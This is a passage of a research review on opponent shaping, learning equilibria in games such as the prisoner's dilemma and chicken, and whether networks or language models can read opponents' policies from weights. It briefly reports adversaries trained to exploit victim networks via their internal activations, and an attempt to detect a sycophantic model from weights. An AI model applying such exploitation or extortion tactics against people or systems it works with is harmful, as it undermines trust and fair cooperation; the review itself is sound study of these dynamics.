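A learner that anticipates its opponent's learning can push the opponent to yield. In one of Hutter's examples, an SOS learner with η = 3 met one with η = 1. The learner with the higher η moved toward going straight without using any prediction. Its opponent could then get 0 by swerving or −30 by crashing, and it learned to swerve. Game theorists compare this tactic to throwing the steering wheel out of the window. It works because the learner's behaviour doesn't respond to its opponent's, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma a learner gains by responding.

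Both learners do badly if each predicts that the other will yield. Suppose both nearly always go straight. Each would gain by swerving more, and the naive gradient points that way. But a learner with a large η predicts that its opponent is about to start swerving, and going straight is the better reply if the opponent swerves more than three-quarters of the time. Both learners make this prediction, so neither swerves and both get −30.

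These crashes appeared when Hutter combined a large η with the first-order formulas from the original LOLA and SOS papers. Those formulas extend the opponent's current slope in a straight line, so they can predict a much larger change than a probability can undergo. SOS did not prevent the crashes, even though Letcher and colleagues designed it to avoid this kind of arrogance. It only keeps the update from pointing against LookAhead, and here LookAhead can push towards going straight.

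With the exact calculation used in the rest of the study, the outcomes were less severe but still not very cooperative. Two LOLA learners most often both swerved at some intermediate values of η. Two SOS learners did no better than naive ones at any value. Over a wide range of η, repeated chicken produced more mutual swerving than one-round chicken with prediction, so letting players predict each other was, if anything, less useful here than letting them remember earlier rounds.

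### Choosing a learning algorithm as a game

The people or organisations that deploy learners, called principals in this literature, also face a strategic choice. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, define a learning game as one in which each principal submits a learning algorithm and receives the rewards it earns. A learning equilibrium is a pair of algorithms such that neither principal can gain by submitting a different one. This resembles program equilibrium, except that the algorithms need not be able to read each other.

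Hutter treats the choice of η as a game of this kind. Each principal receives the payoff of the single round played after 1,000 steps of learning. The tables below give the row learner's average payoff when both principals submit LOLA. In the prisoner's dilemma:

| | η = 1 | η = 3 | η = 10 | η = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **η = 1** | 28.80 | 29.55 | 29.50 | 29.71 |
| **η = 3** | 29.37 | 29.79 | 29.08 | 29.58 |
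| **η = 10** | 29.41 | 28.70 | 28.98 | 27.59 |
| **η = 30** | 29.14 | 29.59 | 27.99 | 23.89 |

And in chicken:

| | η = 1 | η = 3 | η = 10 | η = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **η = 1** | 22.50 | 9.80 | 39.99 | 39.60 |
| **η = 3** | 33.00 | 21.17 | 39.39 | 38.80 |
| **η = 10** | 0.00 | 1.00 | 19.94 | 9.83 |
| **η = 30** | 0.40 | 1.20 | 29.43 | 19.66 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the choice of η hardly matters unless both principals pick a high value. A principal who submits η = 3 does about as well as possible against every opponent in the table, given error margins of up to 1.56. If both do so, each gets 29.79. Principals also have no incentive to compete by submitting ever higher values. A learner with η = 3 earns 29.37 against one with η = 1, which earns 29.55.

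In chicken, η = 3 is again the best choice or close to it in every column, but mostly because it beats learners with other values of η. It earns 33.00 against η = 1 and nearly 40 against the two highest values. When both principals choose it, they get only 21.17 each, barely more than naive learners. Looking further ahead doesn't help here either, since a learner with η = 10 gets nothing against one with η = 1. Hutter suggests that a high η fails because it relies on the opponent continuing in its current direction for longer than it does.

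Both principals choosing η = 3 is therefore a learning equilibrium in both tables, but it solves only the prisoner's dilemma. The tables also leave out some obvious options, such as a program for chicken that always goes straight and never learns. A learner would probably yield to it, and the principal who submitted it would get close to 40.

The choice between LOLA and SOS can be a social dilemma. Hutter matched the two in the tandem game, where two LOLA learners do worse than two SOS learners. LOLA exploited SOS, so each principal does better by submitting LOLA whatever the other submits, and both end up worse off than if they had both submitted SOS. SOS is also a weaker bargainer in an ultimatum game where one player offers the other either $5 or $2 out of $10, and the other can refuse the $2, leaving both with nothing. An SOS responder always learns to accept the $2 more often, because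 it is better than nothing. A LOLA responder sometimes learns to accept it less often, which gives the proposer a reason to offer $5.

Clifton and Riché propose that principals agree in advance on what counts as a good joint outcome. Their algorithm, learning tit-for-tat, learns a policy that maximizes the sum of both players' rewards. The learners see each other's actions and rewards but not each other's policies, so the algorithm uses a statistical test to check whether the opponent's actions fit the same kind of learning, and punishes the opponent for one episode if they do not. Two such learners reached the cooperative outcome in an iterated prisoner's dilemma and in Coin Game, where players on a grid can take coins of their own colour or harm the other player by taking theirs. An opponent built to cheat without failing the test also ended up cooperating. An agreed welfare measure could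 in principle also settle who yields in chicken, but the experiments did not include that game.

### Limits of the set-up

Hutter's experiment shows that gradient learning can lead to conditional cooperation in a space of four parameters, where such policies are never far away, but not that a learner could find one in the far larger space of neural networks or computer programs. The learners also know their opponent's parameters and payoffs exactly and can differentiate through its next update. Source code can't be differentiated this way, and an opponent may not reveal its payoffs. Even with full access, LOLA is hard to use with large models because its computational requirements grow with the square of the number of parameters, as Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues point out in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025).

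LOLA and SOS also treat the opponent as a naive learner, which is wrong whenever both learners use these methods. The learners still cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma despite this error, but it contributed to the crashes in chicken.

### Opponent shaping with larger networks

Later researchers have mostly tried to do without the opponent's parameters. One influential method, Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), treats each episode as one move in a longer game and learns which policies lead the opponent to learn something favourable. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that M-FOS needs no explicit model of how the opponent behaves. In small matrix games it receives the opponent's current policy, but it uses this to choose its own policy for the next episode, so the policy that plays cannot react to a change in the opponent's policy before it acts.

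*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares M-FOS and several other learners in tournaments where they had access to different information. M-FOS and the naive learners received the opponent's policy, while versions of LOLA and a related method estimated that policy from observed actions. SHAPER used only its own history, and DUOS, the study's new method, used its own history and payoffs. DUOS trains a network in advance to produce policy updates that raise an agent's total reward over many matches.

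DUOS came first in the iterated prisoner's dilemma tournament without seeing any opponent's policy. Against a naive learner, it ended up cooperating in 16.4% of rounds while the naive learner cooperated in 92.9%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the exploitation depended on how DUOS's policy had changed during the original matches. Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds overall and 99.8% at the end. The tournament does not isolate the value of seeing an opponent's policy, because the entrants also differed in many other ways, but it shows that a learner can shape others and cooperate with a copy of itself without seeing their policies.

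The chicken results resemble Hutter's. Lee and colleagues had DUOS play chicken with the update rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. SHAPER and M-FOS went straight and DUOS did not yield, so they mostly crashed. SHAPER and M-FOS also had the lowest scores against copies of themselves, well below those of naive learners. M-FOS could see its opponent's policy and SHAPER could not, yet both had this problem. Lee and colleagues suggest that it came from training only against naive learners, which taught both methods mainly to exploit.

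### Language models as learners

Language models can shape one another's learning in the same way. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to play repeated games. The naive copy updated its parameters after each 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, so its training reflected how the naive copy had changed in response to its play. The shaper's prompt contained the previous moves and a count of past outcomes, but not the naive copy's weights.

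In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive copies defected and earned 1 per round each. A shaper earned 3.96 against a naive copy, which earned 0.10. In chicken, the shaper earned 2.98 and its opponent 1.01. A control that only gave one naive learner a longer summary of past play did not produce successful shaping. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test two shapers against each other, so their results don't show whether two language-model shapers would crash in chicken as other shapers did.

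Piche and colleagues aimed for cooperation rather than exploitation. Ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy in three social dilemmas, even though some began by cooperating fairly often. They then trained Qwen 2.5 7B with Advantage Alignment, which adds a term to the usual learning signal. A player's advantage is how much better an action turned out than expected. The added term multiplies the opponent's current advantage by a weighted sum of the player's own past advantages. This produces a form of reciprocity, because training favours actions that help the opponent when the player has recently done well and actions that hurt the opponent when it has done badly.

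In one comparison on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, this method reached 2.96 per round, compared with 1.0 without the extra term. A new learner trained against the frozen cooperative model also learned to cooperate, while learners similarly trained against GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit it. However, two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down. Training requires the other player's advantages, but the finished model uses only the information available to an ordinary player.

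### When reading the opponent does not help

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without an explicit shaping term. They trained recurrent networks on a 100-round iterated prisoner's dilemma. Each network played half its games against another learner and half against simple opponents with randomly drawn cooperation probabilities. The networks had to work out from the moves alone whom they were facing, so they learned to adapt within a game.

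This adaptation made them vulnerable to extortion. A new learner trained against a frozen network learned to make it cooperate on unfair terms. When two learners with extortionate policies trained against each other, each pushed the other toward more cooperation. This cooperation sometimes collapsed with one of the two training algorithms, but both algorithms reached cooperation under the full mixed training.

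Weis and colleagues also tried telling the networks whom they were facing. At the start of each game, a network received the full policy of a simple opponent, or a string of zeros if the opponent was another learner. The learners now ended in mutual defection. The zeros told them that they were facing a learner, so they no longer had to adapt during the game to find out, and the pressure that had led to cooperation disappeared. The experiment did not test whether learners would cooperate if they could read each other's policies, because no learner received another learner's parameters.

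*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) compared reading with inference more directly. The learner chose how much to donate to other players, who treated it according to its reputation. One version could read the other players' internal parameters, while another fitted its own models of them to their public behaviour. Both reached 99% of the payoff of a full-cooperation reference. Inference was enough here, but the other players followed fixed rules and did not adapt to the learner.

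Two other recent lines of work do let the players themselves use information about each other's programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives policies the opponent's source code as an input. Duclaux and colleagues vary how much each program can find out about its opponent and report that more transparency leads to more cooperation, though they use replicator dynamics rather than gradient learning.

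## Networks that take another network's parameters as input

Hutter's learners had a built-in way of predicting their opponents and only had to learn how to use the predictions. A neural network in a program game would have to learn the reading as well. A network's program is, in effect, its list of weights, so the opponent's weights would be part of its input. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x. If θ_A and θ_B are the two players' weights, they cooperate with probabilities

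c_A = f(θ_B; θ_A) and c_B = f(θ_A; θ_B).

To act like FairBot, A's network must determine from θ_B what B's network does when it is given θ_A. A's network therefore also needs access to its own weights, θ_A, for example as a second input.

No published study appears to have trained two networks on each other's raw weights until they reached stable conditional cooperation. Researchers have solved parts of the problem, mostly in settings where only one network reads the other.

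### The size of the input

A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every connection between an input and a hidden unit. To read an opponent with 1,000 parameters, a network with 64 units in its first hidden layer needs 64,000 weights in that layer alone. To read this network in the same way, the opponent would need more than 4 million weights, far more than its original 1,000 parameters. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes this as a recursive loop in which each network must grow to read the other. Two fully connected networks with hidden layers can never read all of each other's parameters, because each would have to be larger than the other.

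Recurrent networks and transformers avoid the loop because they apply the same weights to each piece of their input. They can therefore process an input longer than their own list of weights, much as FairBot can examine a program longer than itself. Language models work this way too, so they are another candidate for reading weights. The size of the input still makes learning harder. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* points out that at least one of the two networks must take in a network with at least as many parameters as its own, whereas most successes of machine learning use models far larger than their inputs.

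### Different weights, same behaviour

A harder problem is that many different lists of weights produce the same behaviour. Consider a tiny network that plays the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Its input x is 1 if the opponent cooperated in the last round and −1 if the opponent defected. Two hidden units multiply x by w₁ and w₂ and replace negative results with zero. The output is

y = v₁ max(0, w₁x) + v₂ max(0, w₂x),

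and the network cooperates if y is positive. Here are three such networks:

| | w₁ | w₂ | v₁ | v₂ | y after cooperation | y after defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Tit-for-tat, units swapped** | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Reverse tit-for-tat** | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Swapping the two hidden units changes all four weights but not the behaviour. The behaviour reverses when only the last two weights are changed, so similar weights are a poor guide to similar behaviour. Averaging the two versions of tit-for-tat gives four zeros, a network that always defects. No weighted sum of the four numbers can distinguish tit-for-tat from its reverse for both orders of the hidden units, because the two versions of each strategy cancel out, giving both strategies the same average score.

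A layer of 256 hidden units has more than 10⁵⁰⁰ possible orders. With units like these, doubling w₁ and halving v₁ also leaves what the network does unchanged. *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022) notes that any policy with a hidden layer has such symmetries.

### Ignoring the order of hidden units

One remedy is to build the reader so that order cannot affect it. The reader applies the same function g to each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights and adds up the results:

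S = g(w₁, v₁) + g(w₂, v₂).

Swapping the units only reorders the terms, so the sum stays the same. With g(w, v) = wv, both versions of tit-for-tat give 2 and reverse tit-for-tat gives −2. The product also stays the same when w doubles and v halves. But a single sum loses information, because a network with weights (1, −1, 1, 1) always cooperates and one with weights (1, −1, −1, −1) always defects, yet both give 0. A practical reader network would learn a g with several outputs.

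Deeper networks need a more elaborate version, because reordering the neurons in one layer also rearranges the weights leading into the next. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* says that learning to read weights regardless of order has no viable solution at present. That seems too pessimistic when the network being read is fixed. In 2023, groups led by Aviv Navon and Allan Zhou published deep networks that handle these reorderings, and Zhou's group used theirs to predict the accuracy of image classifiers from their weights. That task was not a game, however, and the classifiers did not read the other network in return or change in response to it, as an opponent would.

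### Fingerprints from behaviour

If g(w, v) is v max(0, w), the sum S is the small network's output when x = 1. Running a network on a chosen input therefore also gives a description of it that doesn't depend on the order of its units. Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) use this approach in *Policy Evaluation Networks*. They feed every policy the same set of made-up situations, called probe states, and join its outputs into a short list of numbers, called a fingerprint. A second network predicts from the fingerprint how well the policy will score. Training adjusts both the second network's weights and the probe states to improve this prediction.

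One of their tests used Cart Pole, a task in which a policy balances a pole on a moving cart. They generated 1,000 random policies, kept only those that scored at most 30 out of 100, and trained the evaluation network on them. They then adjusted new policies to raise the score the network predicted. For policies without a hidden layer, raw weights and fingerprints worked about equally well, and the new policies scored around 70. With one hidden layer, raw weights did not work, but fingerprints of 40 numbers, taken from 20 probe states, led to near-optimal policies from all five starting points.

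Those policies had a hidden layer of 30 units and only about 200 weights, so input size is unlikely to explain the failure. Harb and colleagues say a flat list of weights loses information about how the layers depend on each other. The ambiguity in the order of hidden units could also explain the failure, since it arises only in the policies with a hidden layer.

In *Parameter-Based Value Functions*, Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020) also trained networks to evaluate policies from their parameters. These networks took the raw weights as input and failed when there were many of them. In *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) replaced the weights with fingerprints. In Swimmer, a task in which a simulated worm has to move forward, this reduced a policy's weights, about 70,000 of them, to 400 numbers, two for each of its answers in 200 probe states.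 The evaluation network also worked for a type of policy not seen in training. Linear policies adjusted to raise its predictions scored 345, compared with 360 for the best neural network in the training data.

A few probe states can be enough to reproduce most of a policy's performance. Faccio and colleagues recorded what a near-optimal Swimmer policy did in three learned probe states. A new network trained to copy only those three actions scored 355, compared with 364 for the original. But in Walker, another simulated body, the method needed at least 50 probe states to score above 2,000.

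All of these tasks had a single player, so the policies could not read the evaluator and had no incentive to mislead it. An opponent in a program game might respond cooperatively to the probes but defect in the actual game.

### A detective that questions the agent

*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) used a similar kind of questioning in a social dilemma. LOLA and its successor POLA look only a few learning steps ahead, so an opponent that keeps learning for longer can find ways to exploit them. To fix this, Best Response Shaping trains an agent against a "detective", a network that approximates the best response to whatever agent it faces.

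The main test was Coin Game, on a three-by-three grid. Before each move, the detective considers each of its possible actions in turn. It simulates taking that action and then moving at random for a few steps while the agent plays normally, and it estimates its own reward from 16 such simulations. The list of estimates is its description of the agent, and it changes with the state of the game. Training has three parts:

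1. The detective learns to maximize its own reward against the current agent and slightly altered copies of earlier ones.
2. The agent learns to maximize its reward against the detective. Its gradient includes a term for how a change in the agent's parameters would change the detective's actions.
3. The agent also plays against itself, with a gradient equivalent to sharing rewards between the two copies.

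The second part gives the agent a reason to retaliate, because the detective will notice if defecting against the agent pays. After training, Aghajohari and colleagues discarded the detective and tested the agent against a planning program that searches for the best response by simulating many continuations of the game. The program always cooperated with their agent but exploited POLA. Two copies of the new agent scored 0.33 each, close to the 0.34 that unconditional cooperators get, while two POLA agents scored 0.23. Against an opponent that always defected, the new agent scored −0.11 and POLA scored −0.03. An unconditional cooperator would have scored −0.31, so the new agent did retaliate, although less strongly than POLA.

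Without self-play, agents learned extortionate policies and did not cooperate with their own copies. Self-play also changed what the agent learned in a six-round prisoner's dilemma, where the detective was an exhaustive tree search instead of a network that queries the agent. The agent learned tit-for-tat with self-play, but without it learned to defect first and then copy the opponent.

Only the detective examines its opponent; the agent responds just to past moves. This would not produce cooperation in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, because the detective would always defect and the agent would learn to defect too. If both players read each other, the problem of endless simulation returns. Aghajohari and colleagues could not test their planning program against a copy of itself for this reason, since it has no way to end the simulation, as grounded FairBot does by cooperating blindly.

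### Meta-policies that see both players' policies

M-FOS, which chooses its policy for each episode based on the opponent's previous one, comes closer to mutual reading. In the matrix games in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), a small network called the meta-policy makes this choice. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The meta-policy takes as input the ten numbers that make up both players' previous policies.

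Lu and colleagues set the payoffs at −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got −3. M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14, less than the −2 for mutual defection. M-FOS alternated between policies that rewarded cooperation and policies that exploited it, and the naive learner adapted too slowly to keep up.

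Another opponent could see M-FOS's next policy in advance and took a thousand gradient steps towards the best response. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, better than it would get from mutual cooperation, with a policy close to a known form of extortion. A player that reads its opponent and only best-responds lets the opponent choose the terms. To resist extortion, it would have to refuse some offers that are better than nothing, as the LOLA responder sometimes did in Hutter's ultimatum game.

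To prepare M-FOS agents to play each other, Lu and colleagues first trained each agent against naive learners, then gradually replaced the naive learners with other M-FOS agents. The agents ended up mostly playing tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01. In chicken, where a crash gave each player −100, two M-FOS agents averaged −0.01 and two LOLA agents averaged −85.96. This supports Lee and colleagues' suggestion that the M-FOS agents in their later tournament crashed into each other because they had trained only against naive learners.

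Here both players read each other and cooperate in a social dilemma. But each reads only a handful of probabilities, with no hidden units to put in order. The meta-policies, the networks that choose those probabilities, don't see each other's weights. And because the games are repeated, the players can cooperate by responding to past moves.

The approach doesn't extend easily to larger policies. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) studies a version of M-FOS that replaces the meta-policy network with a table. If each of the ten probabilities could take only ten values, the table would need 10 billion rows to cover every pair of policies. In Coin Game, where the policies are neural networks, Lu and colleagues gave M-FOS a record of the previous episode's play instead of the opponent's parameters. Two M-FOS agents still scored 20.56 each, compared with 4.25 for two ordinary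 reinforcement learners.

### Adversaries that see a victim's activations

A player could also read its opponent's activations, the values a network's units take while it processes an input. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries to beat fixed opponents in a simulated football game. At each step, an adversary could see some combination of its opponent's action probabilities, the opponent's estimate of how well it was doing, and the activations in the opponent's last layer. Adversaries in a control group saw only the game.

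Across 20 victims, all of the adversaries with inside information beat the control group. Those that saw activations did best, matching the control group's 50-million-step performance after only 5 million training steps. This is good evidence that a network can learn to use another network's internals, at least when it trains against one fixed victim. The order of hidden units was not an obstacle, because each input always came from the same unit of the same victim. An adversary that met a new victim in every match could not have relied on that consistency.

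The victims could not read the adversaries, and the game was close to zero-sum, so there was almost nothing to gain from cooperating.

### Reading in both directions

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, whose final version appeared in 2023, reports that its authors knew of no successful project that trained general-purpose models such as neural networks under full transparency. The only published work on machine learning in program games that they knew of was Hutter's. Besides the size of the input, they cite the rarity of full transparency in the real world and the many equilibria it creates, some of them worse than the equilibrium of the base game. They replaced the opponent's weights with a single noisy score of how differently the two policies behave, and after special pretraining 26 of 28 pairs of networks ended up partly cooperative. (*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent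 Task Solving* avoids weights altogether with PIBR, an algorithm in which language models write policies as source code, while *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) studies similarity signals between language models.)

A fingerprint could support cooperation even if it were a single number, given the right probe. Suppose each network sees only whether its opponent plays "C" or "D" when shown "C". A network that cooperates on seeing "C" and defects on seeing "D" has the fingerprint "C", so two of them cooperate and get 3 each. A network that defects on seeing "C" has the fingerprint "D", so against this network its opponent defects and it gets 1. The cooperating pair is therefore in equilibrium, and neither network has to simulate the other or take in its weights.

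The scheme fails if the probe gives the opponent "D" instead, because the probe has to match the input the network will receive in the game. Two networks that cooperate on any input would then both have the fingerprint "C". One of them could switch to cooperating on "D" and defecting on "C". It would keep its fingerprint, receive "C" in the game and earn 5.

Even with the right probe, two learners would still have to find these networks and then avoid drifting towards unconditional cooperation. Hutter's naive learners faced both problems.

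## Whether language models can read a policy from its weights

In December 2025, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* still called it "practically intractable" to make one deep network's policy depend on another's weights. By November 2026, researchers had found that general-purpose language models can read small networks from a printed list of weights, without training for the task. The tests closest to program games are in Crayton's *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026), where the networks play repeated games with two players and two actions, such as the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

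### How weights hold a strategy

Each network has 32 hidden units and 1,218 weights. It is recurrent, which means its hidden units receive their own values from the previous round along with the new input. That input contains only the opponent's last move and a signal marking the first round, so the network has to store anything older in its hidden units.

Such a network can implement a state machine, a strategy that consists of states, an action for each state, and a rule for which state follows each of the opponent's moves. Tit-for-tat has two states. It cooperates in one and defects in the other, and the opponent's last move determines which comes next. A single hidden unit can hold this strategy. Let d be 1 if the opponent defected in the last round and 0 otherwise, and let r be the weight that connects the unit to its own previous value. The unit's value in round t is

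hₜ = max(0, dₜ + r hₜ₋₁),

and the network defects whenever hₜ is above ½. With r = 0, the unit simply reports the opponent's last move, and the network plays tit-for-tat. With r = 1, the unit never returns to zero after a defection, so the network defects forever, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. To tell the two apart, a reader has to find one weight and work out its effect over several rounds.

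Larger machines need more units. One general method uses one unit for each combination of state and opponent's move, plus one for the first round, so a machine with n states takes 2n + 1 units. The compiler Crayton used to turn machines into weights needs the same number.

Crayton produced the networks in three ways. Some are the compiler's direct output, which leaves the machine's structure fairly visible. Others are obfuscated versions of that output, with the hidden units reordered and rescaled and padding added, none of which changes what the network does. The rest learned their strategy by gradient descent.

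### Four tasks with exact answers

The model was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a mid-size open model. It answered each question in a single reply, without running code or receiving feedback.

| Task | The model receives | It must return | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identify** | A network's weights | The network's action after each of 15 histories | 34 of 36 |
| **Read** | A network's weights | The state machine | 62 of 66 |
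| **Write** | The game and a description of the opponents | An optimal policy | 20 of 20 as a state machine; 18 of 20 as a list of non-zero weights; 13 of 20 with every weight written out |
| **Repair** | A network with one output changed | Corrected weights | 4 of 18 |

The 15 histories consist of the start of the game and every sequence of up to three opponent moves. In the reading task, the returned machine must match the network on every sequence of up to ten moves.

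For writing and repair, the evaluator computes a policy's exact value. The player faces one of several opponent types, each a state machine with a known probability pᵢ, and the game continues with probability δ = 0.9 after each round. If A is the player's payoff and aₜ and oₜ are the two moves in round t, the policy's value is

V = Σᵢ pᵢ (1 − δ) Σₜ δᵗ A(aₜ, oₜ).

The player doesn't know which type it faces, but it can be in only finitely many situations, so the evaluator can also compute the highest possible value. A policy passes if its value is within a billionth of that maximum. Scoring policies on sampled games could not distinguish an optimal policy from one that errs only in rare situations.

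Of the 62 machines that passed, 61 matched the network's own machine except in how the states were numbered. The two failures on the identify task were on the same network, and each time the model gave the right actions but shifted them by one position. Reordering the hidden units, which causes simple weight-reading networks to fail, did not measurably reduce the model's accuracy. On the six machines that appeared in all three versions, the model recovered 16 of 18 from the compiler's output, all 18 from the obfuscated weights, and all 18 from the trained weights.

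In the writing task, the model always found an optimal strategy when it could state the strategy as a machine, so its failures in the other formats came from turning the strategy into numbers. Repairing a network was much harder. The planted fault affected two weights, but the model typically changed only one. In only five of 18 replies, it named the round in which the network first went wrong. Crayton suspected that the phrase "changed in one output" had misled the model. With different wording, it typically changed two weights, but only two of 18 replies repaired the network.

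### Whether the model was remembering textbook strategies

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger appear in many textbooks, so a model might recognize them from a few clues without working through the weights. Crayton therefore included random machines that have no name, and the model gave all 15 actions correctly in 10 of 12 replies about them. It was also right in all six replies about networks whose weights had been shuffled. These networks no longer implemented any designed strategy, so the model could only have worked out what they do from the weights.

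In 17 of the 20 writing problems, no well-known strategy was optimal. The model solved all 17 when it could answer with a machine, and 10 of them when it had to write every weight. An evolutionary search over the weights solved none of the 20, even with 10,000 exact evaluations per problem.

This is good evidence that the model simulated the networks, but it comes from one model and only a few networks, and the 95% interval for the reading task runs from 85% to 98%.

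### Naming a game and describing a policy

Crayton was following up experiments in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of networks trained to play four simple grid-based video games. Astra named all four games without any tools. It also wrote a network for Breakout that scored 517, while one trained by a standard reinforcement learning method scored 25. Takehi and colleagues call this kind of reading and writing "weight-space programming".

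Identifying a game from a network's weights is weaker evidence of reading ability than recovering the policy. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that the prompt labelled the inputs by role, such as "agent" or "moving objects", and that each input belonged to a known square of the grid. Three lines of Python turn the first layer into a heatmap on which a person can spot Breakout's paddle. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, adds that the evidence consists of four correct answers on games the researchers had designed. Astra failed in all four attempts to tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic.

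The basic result has held up in replications. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 of 12 runs but fell to chance when the weights were shuffled. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reports correct answers for three games from a much smaller model. Goworek and colleagues tested this model over more runs and found it less reliable, with correct answers in 50 of 132 runs, compared with 17 of 116 when the weights were shuffled.

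Goworek and colleagues also trained networks on three new games. Astra recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. In Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game, but it wrongly described the agent as hitting a mole by stepping on it. The agent has to stand on the mole and choose the "do nothing" action. An opponent in a program game would need this information about how the game works.

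Networks that a language model has written are easier to read. Two models independently translated Astra's Breakout network into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The models could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) describes written networks as "programs in network form". A player that wants its opponent to understand its policy could therefore submit such a network, although some strategies are hard to write this way. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had a language model write networks for ten games. Six played correctly in every reachable position. The two for chess endgames found 84.9% and 100% of immediate checkmates but succeeded in only 0.57% and 9.13% of full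 games.

### Arithmetic and guesswork

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, is more sceptical that language models can read weights. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters and allowed it no tools. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photos in ten classes, Claude correctly found that the output weights form two groups, one for vehicles and one for animals. When Ahmed reordered the outputs, Claude found the groups in their new positions but still named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order, and its interpretations of nine pairs were all wrong. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photos.

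Ahmed concludes that the model's reading is "local arithmetic plus dataset priors". The model calculates simple properties of the first and last layers and fills in the rest with assumptions drawn from familiar datasets. Most of these tests were run only once, and none required the model to compute a network's output for a given input, which Ahmed calls the most direct test of whether the model can trace a network's computation.

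Crayton's identify task is a test of that kind, on networks about a hundred times smaller and with a different model. The two findings are compatible, because a model can follow a few moves through 32 hidden units within one reply, while Ahmed notes that following 125,000 weights by hand may be infeasible for any reader. With the image classifiers, the model also had to guess what each output meant. This problem rarely comes up in program games, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma, for example, knows which output means "cooperate".

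### Larger networks and models with tools

Two benchmarks let models analyse weights with code. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) sets 42 tasks on networks with 2,000 to 7 billion parameters. On the ten reading tasks, where agents could not run the network, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.928 out of 1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.470. These scores are lower bounds, because any run that the automatic audit flagged for a possible rule violation counted as zero. They also average over networks of very different sizes, so they don't show how quickly reading gets worse as networks grow. Fixing networks was again harder than reading them. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.571 on the nine fixing tasks it attempted, and Opus 5.5 scored 0.404 on all 13 fixing tasks.

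Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, let Astra use Python and run the network up to 50 times per problem. Astra solved all 448 problems whose answer followed from the weights alone. In 20 of these, it had to work out after how many steps the output of a recurrent network with six counters would repeat. It solved these without running the networks, although the answer could exceed 10 trillion steps. Astra solved only 514 of the 742 problems that depended on how a network would behave on real data that Astra could not see. The trained networks in this benchmark had at most about 400,000 parameters, and the largest hand-built one had about 2.4 million.

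### Reading an opponent in a program game

These results suggest that a player could read an opponent's small policy network well enough to base its own action on what it reads. Suppose that a player in a single-round prisoner's dilemma reads its opponent's action from the weights, correctly with probability q, and copies it. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the opponent earns on average 3q by cooperating and 5(1 − q) + q = 5 − 4q by defecting. The opponent does better by cooperating if q is above 5/7, or about 71%. In Crayton's identify task, the model got 528 of 540 individual actions right, or 98%.

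However, the networks in that task respond to past moves, not to each other's weights. Fifteen short histories reveal much of what a small state machine does, but a network that took 1,218 weights as input would have far too many possible inputs to list. Its opponent would need to know how it responds to one particular input, the opponent's own program.

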